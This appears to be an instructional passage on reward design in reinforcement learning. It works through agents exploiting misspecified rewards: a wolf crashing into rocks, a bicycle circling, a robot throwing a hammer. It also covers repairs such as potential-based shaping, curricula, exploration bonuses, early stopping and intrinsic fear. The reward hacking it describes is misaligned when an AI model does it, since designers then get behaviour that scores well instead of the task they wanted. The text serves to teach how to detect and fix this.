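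The time penalty is a better number to change, because the wolf crashes to escape it. If the designer cuts the penalty to 0.02 and the accident rate stays the same, chasing becomes the best option for any wolf that catches a sheep in more than 3% of its chases. This weakens the incentive to hurry, since catching a sheep 40 seconds sooner is then worth 0.8 points instead of 4. A faster catch still scores higher, so the best policy is still to hunt quickly.

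When an agent concentrates on one part of a reward, PyTorch's checklist also suggests multiplying the parts instead of adding them. This makes sense when both parts are positive, because the agent then earns little from one without the other. It would fail for the wolf's penalties, because multiplying −1 by −0.1 gives a positive reward.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Designers can also use *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards to lead the agent towards the goal. The circling bicycle mentioned earlier comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their agent had to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote their explanation of the failure. In the first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding towards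 the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, although some retellings say it circled the goal.

Circling scored well because the agent was rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalised for moving away. Suppose it earned one point per metre of progress. On each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius, it would gain about 40 metres towards a distant goal, then lose them without penalty. After 25 laps it would have earned as much shaping reward as by riding the whole way, and it could keep going. Because the reward was misspecified, more training would only have made the agent better at circling.

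The obvious correction is to take away as much for moving back as the agent earned for moving forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

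$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For the wolf, the potential could be minus its distance to the sheep in metres. Without discounting, the wolf gains 4 points (−6 + 10) by moving from 10 metres away to 6, and loses 4 by moving back. It therefore gains no net shaping reward from the loop and still incurs the time penalty. The same holds for any path that returns to its starting distance.

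### The potential at the end of an episode

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what happens when we add up these extra rewards over an episode of $N$ steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If $U$ is the original return, the new return is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

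The agent's actions don't affect the potential of the starting state, $\Phi(s_0)$, so it can't change the ranking of policies. But they do influence where the episode ends, so the potential of the last state, $\Phi(s_N)$, can change the ranking. The designer therefore has to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two endings. One is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10, and the other is worth 0 points and has a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the agent gets 110 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so it does better by choosing the ending worth 0 points.

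The mistake could give the wolf a new odd strategy. Suppose a wolf starts 10 metres from a sheep standing 1 metre from a rock. If the program keeps using the distance as the potential when the wolf crashes, hitting that rock earns 9 points of shaping and loses 1 point plus a little for time. A wolf that couldn't catch anything would learn to crash into the rocks nearest to sheep. If the potential is zero at every ending, shaping adds exactly 10 points to every episode from that starting point, whether the wolf catches the sheep, crashes or runs out of time.

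Grześ also sets the potential to zero at time limits, which is correct if the limit is part of the task. If the learning program treats the limit as an interruption, its update already includes an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, and setting the potential to zero would distort that update. In that case, the potential should keep its ordinary value.

The guarantee also applies to a bad optimum. On the cliff grid where a fall ends the episode and loses 10 points, a potential equal to minus the number of steps to the goal is −13 at the start, so without discounting it adds 13 points to every episode. Walking to the goal now scores 0 instead of −13, and jumping scores 3 instead of −10, so jumping is still ahead by 3 points. Potential-based shaping can help an agent that is stuck under a good reward, but it cannot repair a reward that favours the wrong policy.

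### Why training may still miss the preserved optimum

The theorem of Ng and colleagues concerns which policy is best, but training may never reach that policy. The wolf at the fence, described earlier, is an example. Its reward for getting closer to the sheep was potential-based shaping without discounting, yet it lost reward with every step towards the gap. A better potential would be based on the distance the wolf has to walk, which is nine metres from where it stands and five from the gap, but the designer would need to know about the fence to use it.

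Discounting also gives the wolf shaping reward for standing still. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per second, a wolf that stands still 10 metres from a sheep gets 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 points of shaping per second, which exactly cancels its time penalty. At 30 metres it gets 0.3 points per second, which is more than the penalty. The wolf loses these gains later, because the total shaping over an episode is the same for every policy. But early in training, the program receives the immediate reward long before it has a good estimate of the rest.

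Müller and Kudenko (2025) show how much this early stage matters in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Q-learning agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid from corner to corner, with an ordinary reward only at the goal. They set the potential of each square to its true value, which is the best information a potential can give. With this potential, the right move from any square earns exactly zero and every wrong move earns less.

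Agents whose table of estimates started at 1 or at −1 still had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Agents that started at zero, or within 0.01 of it, converged quickly. If every estimate starts at 1, any move the agent tries, even the right one, looks worse than the moves it hasn't tried, so it has to work through all the alternatives. If every estimate starts at −1, a slightly wrong move can look better than the untried ones, so the agent repeats the first passable move it finds. The optimum was the same in every run. This is a toy problem, but the potential was perfect, so the failures can't be due to a badly chosen potential.

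Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every state except the terminal ones, chosen to match the agent's initial value estimates and the ordinary reward. This leaves the best policy unchanged. They warn that it can attach a large shaping reward to every terminal state. The agent may then try to end the episode in any way it can if that reward is positive, or avoid all terminal states, including the goal, if it is negative.

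The wolf would have this problem even without the constant. If the potential is minus the distance and the sheep is 30 metres away, the potential jumps from −30 to zero when the wolf hits a rock. Its first crash earns about 29 points at once. A successful hunt earns the same 30 points of shaping gradually, plus 10 for the sheep, but the untrained wolf hasn't completed one. A designer who added this shaping to stop the crashing could make it worse for a long time.

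For tasks with a reward at the goal, Müller and Kudenko work out a safe range for the potentials. If the estimates start at zero, each potential should lie above the ordinary reward per step and below the reward for the goal. For the wolf, the range is between −0.1 and 10. A potential of 0.2 points for every metre closer to the sheep than 30 metres stays within this range, rising from 0 at 30 metres to 6 at the sheep. The last step of a successful hunt still earns about 4 points, and a crash never earns anything.

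Many designers don't use potentials. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping without the guarantee. These designers can still use the theorem to identify which intermediate rewards need checking for loops.

### Demonstrations and easier starts

When an agent is stuck, the designer can leave the reward alone and change what the agent experiences. The most direct way is to give it demonstrations. In the 1990s, Schaal considered using demonstrations to set a program's initial value estimates or policy in *Learning From Demonstration*, reasoning that people rarely learn a task from scratch either. A designer who has already used demonstrations to diagnose the problem can keep the resulting agent as the repair.

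Demonstrations that worked as a test can still fail as a repair, because the agent may copy their faults along with the skill. Some models in the Countdown-Code experiments did this.

When nobody can demonstrate the task, the designer can make it easier at first. Robohub's *Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents* describes a simulated robot that has to put a ring on a peg. From most starting positions, an untrained policy never succeeded and so learned nothing. Penalising the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg produced undesired behaviour. The method instead starts the robot so close to the goal that random movements sometimes succeed, then moves the starting position farther away as the robot learns.

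On the cliff grid, for example, the designer first starts the agent in the square above the goal. An agent moving at random from there reaches the goal on its first move one time in four, while from the usual start it needs at least 13 moves. Once the agent has learned the last step, the designer starts it one square further back, then another.

If the reward is wrong, the agent will unlearn the route when it starts far enough from the goal. On the grid where a fall loses 10 points, walking scores higher than jumping off the cliff if the goal is fewer than ten steps away, but jumping scores higher if the agent starts next to the cliff and more than ten steps from the goal. A designer who saw a well-trained agent start to jump at that distance would have found the fault in the reward.

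The designer could start the wolf with nearby sheep and a short time limit. With a 10-second limit, standing still loses 1 point and crashing loses 1.1, so the wolf has no reason to crash while it learns. The designer can then lengthen the episodes as the wolf's catch rate improves, keeping that rate above the break-even rate for each new limit. If the limit went straight from 10 seconds to 60 while the wolf was succeeding in 30% of its chases, chasing would average −3 points and the wolf would go back to crashing into the rock.

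### Making the agent explore more

The simplest way to increase exploration is to force it. In the two-parameter model, the wolf that started with a 1% catch rate practically never recovered. If the program made it chase in at least 5% of episodes, its catch rate would pass the break-even point of 49% within about 220 units. Early on, the forced chases would lower its average return by only about a quarter of a point per episode. A wolf trained without exact gradients would need longer.

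Forced random moves work less well when success takes a long sequence of them. Many methods therefore add an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus usually shrinks as a situation becomes familiar. A wolf that earned 0.2 points per second for exploring new parts of the field would no longer lose points by staying alive, and it would meet more sheep.

But a bonus changes the reward, so it can change which policy is best. While the bonus lasts, the wolf might do better by touring the field than by catching a sheep and ending the episode. PyTorch's checklist recommends giving the task's own reward priority over bonuses that don't fade by themselves, for example by reducing those bonuses on a schedule. It also suggests training a separate policy on the bonus alone and using it to find varied starting points for the main policy. If the bonus fades before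 the agent learns anything, the designer can slow the part of the program that measures novelty.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert exploration bonuses into a potential-based form so that the bonuses no longer change which policies are best. They report that, on the cliff grid and a task with a locked door, their method prevented agents from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. The conversion removes the risk that the bonus becomes the goal, but agents can still get stuck for other reasons.

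An agent given bonuses may also reach a promising place once and never get back there. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this by keeping an archive of situations it has reached, along with the best way it has found to reach each one. It picks a promising situation, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then tries random actions, adding any new situations to the archive. The first version returned to a situation by restoring a saved state of the simulator.

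The best-known test of Go-Explore was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. The algorithm averaged more than 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best. With extra information about the game, such as the player's position and the keys collected, it averaged over 650,000. A second stage trained a policy on the best action sequences so that the policy could cope with small random disturbances.

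For a wolf in a simulator, this would mean saving the simulation when the wolf was close to a sheep and practising from there. It is much harder with a physical robot, which can't jump back to a saved state. The designer also has to decide which situations count as different. If the archive recorded only the wolf's position, it would treat a wolf beside a sheep and a wolf alone in the same spot as one situation.

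Irpan wrote in 2018 that no exploration method he knew of worked consistently in all environments, and that he doubted one would appear soon. Go-Explore achieved strong scores on the kind of game he had in mind, but this doesn't refute his claim, because the method depends on design choices suited to the task. More recent work on language models, such as that of Petrenko and colleagues, tries to keep the model's choices varied throughout training.

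Any of these methods will also help an agent find a loophole, so the designer should check the reward before improving the exploration.

### Changing when episodes end

The wolf can escape the time penalty only because a crash ends the episode. If the designer lets the game continue after a crash, a wolf that immediately hits a rock and then stands still scores −1 − 6 = −7. Standing still from the start scores −6. The unskilled chase scores −5.3, assuming the wolf catches nothing after hitting a rock. With the rewards unchanged, chasing is now the best of the three strategies for any wolf that catches a sheep in more than 3% of its chases.

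With this repair, a skilled wolf loses only a point for a collision, so it should run through a rock whenever that saves more than ten seconds. If rocks stand for something the designer wants the wolf to avoid, the penalty has to rise, which makes freezing attractive again.

#### Stopping unproductive episodes

A different approach is to let the training program abandon episodes that are unlikely to teach it much. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, LEAST (short for "learn to stop"), in *The Courage to Stop*. They argue that standard programs waste experience by playing every episode to its end, and that the stored data fill up with poor attempts the program has already learned from.

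LEAST stores the value estimates from recent episodes by step. At each step, it compares the current estimate with a threshold based on the median for that step. If the estimate is below the threshold, LEAST stops the episode and starts a new one. The threshold also depends on how familiar the situation is. Liu and colleagues measure this by the size of the update that the latest step calls for, since large updates suggest that the agent still has something to learn there. When the update is larger than usual, the threshold drops and the episode is more likely to continue. If LEAST keeps stopping episodes early, it also adds more randomness to the agent's actions.

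Liu and colleagues tested LEAST in mazes with long dead ends. As the mazes got longer, an ordinary agent's score fell to around 60 out of 100, while the score with LEAST stayed nearly stable. On four simulated movement tasks, LEAST improved the final performance of three existing algorithms, averaged over five seeds. On one task with camera images, learning was about 30% faster. However, the scores varied more in some cases, and after a restart the agent could repeat the same poor behaviour because its policy had not changed. The added randomness is meant to help prevent this.

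LEAST and the rock both end a bad episode early, but the agent learns different things from them. The wolf at the rock learns that crashing leads to no further losses. With LEAST, the training program stops collecting data, and the agent gets no reward for stopping. In the published procedure, the program stores the latest step, including the state that came next, before it decides whether to stop. The update can therefore still count the losses that would have followed.

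Suppose the wolf's estimated future return is −4, the time penalty is 0.1 per step, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the program treats the stop as an interruption, the target for the last step is −0.1 + 0.99 × (−4) = −4.06. If it wrongly treats the stop as a termination, the target is −0.1. The hopeless situations that triggered the stop would then look like the best ones, and the agent would learn to seek them out. A designer who adds early stopping therefore has to check how the code computes this target.

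Even a correct version could make the wolf's problem worse, because LEAST compares each episode with recent ones. If nearly all recent episodes ended at a rock, the median estimate is about −1.1. By the paper's formula, a chase with an estimate of −5 would continue only if the update were at least 4.5 times its usual size. Otherwise the program would cut off the practice the wolf needs. LEAST suits an agent that wastes time in dead ends, but it is risky for one that already ends episodes too quickly.

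#### Agents that forget a disaster

An earlier method deals with agents that keep returning to disasters they had learned to avoid. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) traced this to forgetting. Q-learning with a neural network usually trains on a store of recent experience. As the agent improves, examples of disasters disappear from the store, the network's estimates for them drift, and the policy can move back towards them. A large penalty doesn't prevent this, because the examples of the penalty disappear too.

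Their demonstration was a game in which a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The right policy is to climb when below a certain height and descend when above it. The agent quickly learned this policy, but with more training it switched to always climbing and fell off.

Intrinsic fear adds a second network that predicts the probability $F$ of a disaster within a set number of steps. "Fear" is only a name for this prediction. The program keeps the states that came before every disaster and never discards them. Half of the second network's training examples come from these states and half from safe ones. The main update then subtracts a penalty in proportion to the prediction:

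$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s').$$

On the hill, every agent with this addition stopped falling within 14 runs. The warning has to come early enough. When Lipton and colleagues balanced a pole on a cart with a five-step warning, some runs failed because the pole was already certain to fall by then, so they used 20 steps instead. Training more often on stored disasters without the second network didn't help.

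The method also improved scores in three Atari games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the ordinary agent scored nothing in the time allowed, while the modified agent learned to cross. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score rose but the agent lost lives about as often as before, so the penalty didn't always make it more careful.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters dangerous states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in average reward is at most $\lambda$ times the share of time that the best policy spends in those states. This bound is reassuring when $\lambda$ is 0.5, as in the Atari games, but it is much weaker on the hill, where they set $\lambda$ to 40. If the best policy spent 1% of its time in danger there, the bound would allow a loss of up to 0.4 out of a possible 1.

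Intrinsic fear suits an agent that almost stops crashing and then starts again while training continues under the same rules, so it would be a poor repair for the wolf. Nothing suggests that the wolf had learned to avoid rocks and then forgotten. It hit them because crashing scored better than hunting badly. An extra penalty near rocks, like a larger penalty for hitting them, would lead to a narrow choice between crashing, chasing and freezing.

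### Checking the repaired design

Irpan tells a second-hand story, from a talk he attended, about a repair that replaced one odd strategy with another. A researcher was training a simulated robot hand to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The reward depended on how far the nail went in, and the robot punched the nail in with its own limbs. After the team added a reward for picking up the hammer and retrained the robot, it picked up the hammer but threw it at the nail.

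A short list of possible behaviours would have shown the flaw in the new reward. A robot earns both rewards if it picks up the hammer and uses it properly, if it picks up the hammer and throws it hard enough to drive the nail in equally far, or if it picks up the hammer, puts it down and punches the nail. The designer had no reason to expect the first behaviour over the others. The designer could reward the nail's movement only while the hand is holding the hammer and the hammer is touching the nail, although a robot might then push the nail in without swinging. If the designer only wanted the nail in the wood, punching it had already solved the task.

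After any repair, the designer should recalculate the returns for every strategy on the list, including the old odd strategy and any strategy the repair has made easier. For the wolf, the list should include freezing, following a sheep without catching it, and running through rocks to save time. Calculating the returns at several skill levels is worth the few extra minutes, because a rock penalty of 6 passes this check at a catch rate of 10% but fails it at 8%.

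Repeating the demonstration test can also catch a mistake in the repair, such as a potential that isn't zero when the wolf crashes. If the designer has kept the old network that ran at rocks, scoring it under the new rules takes minutes and shows whether crashing still scores higher than an unskilled chase.

Then the designer trains the agent with several random seeds and watches the highest-scoring episodes, with any temporary bonus or easier start removed. Changing one thing at a time makes the result easier to interpret.
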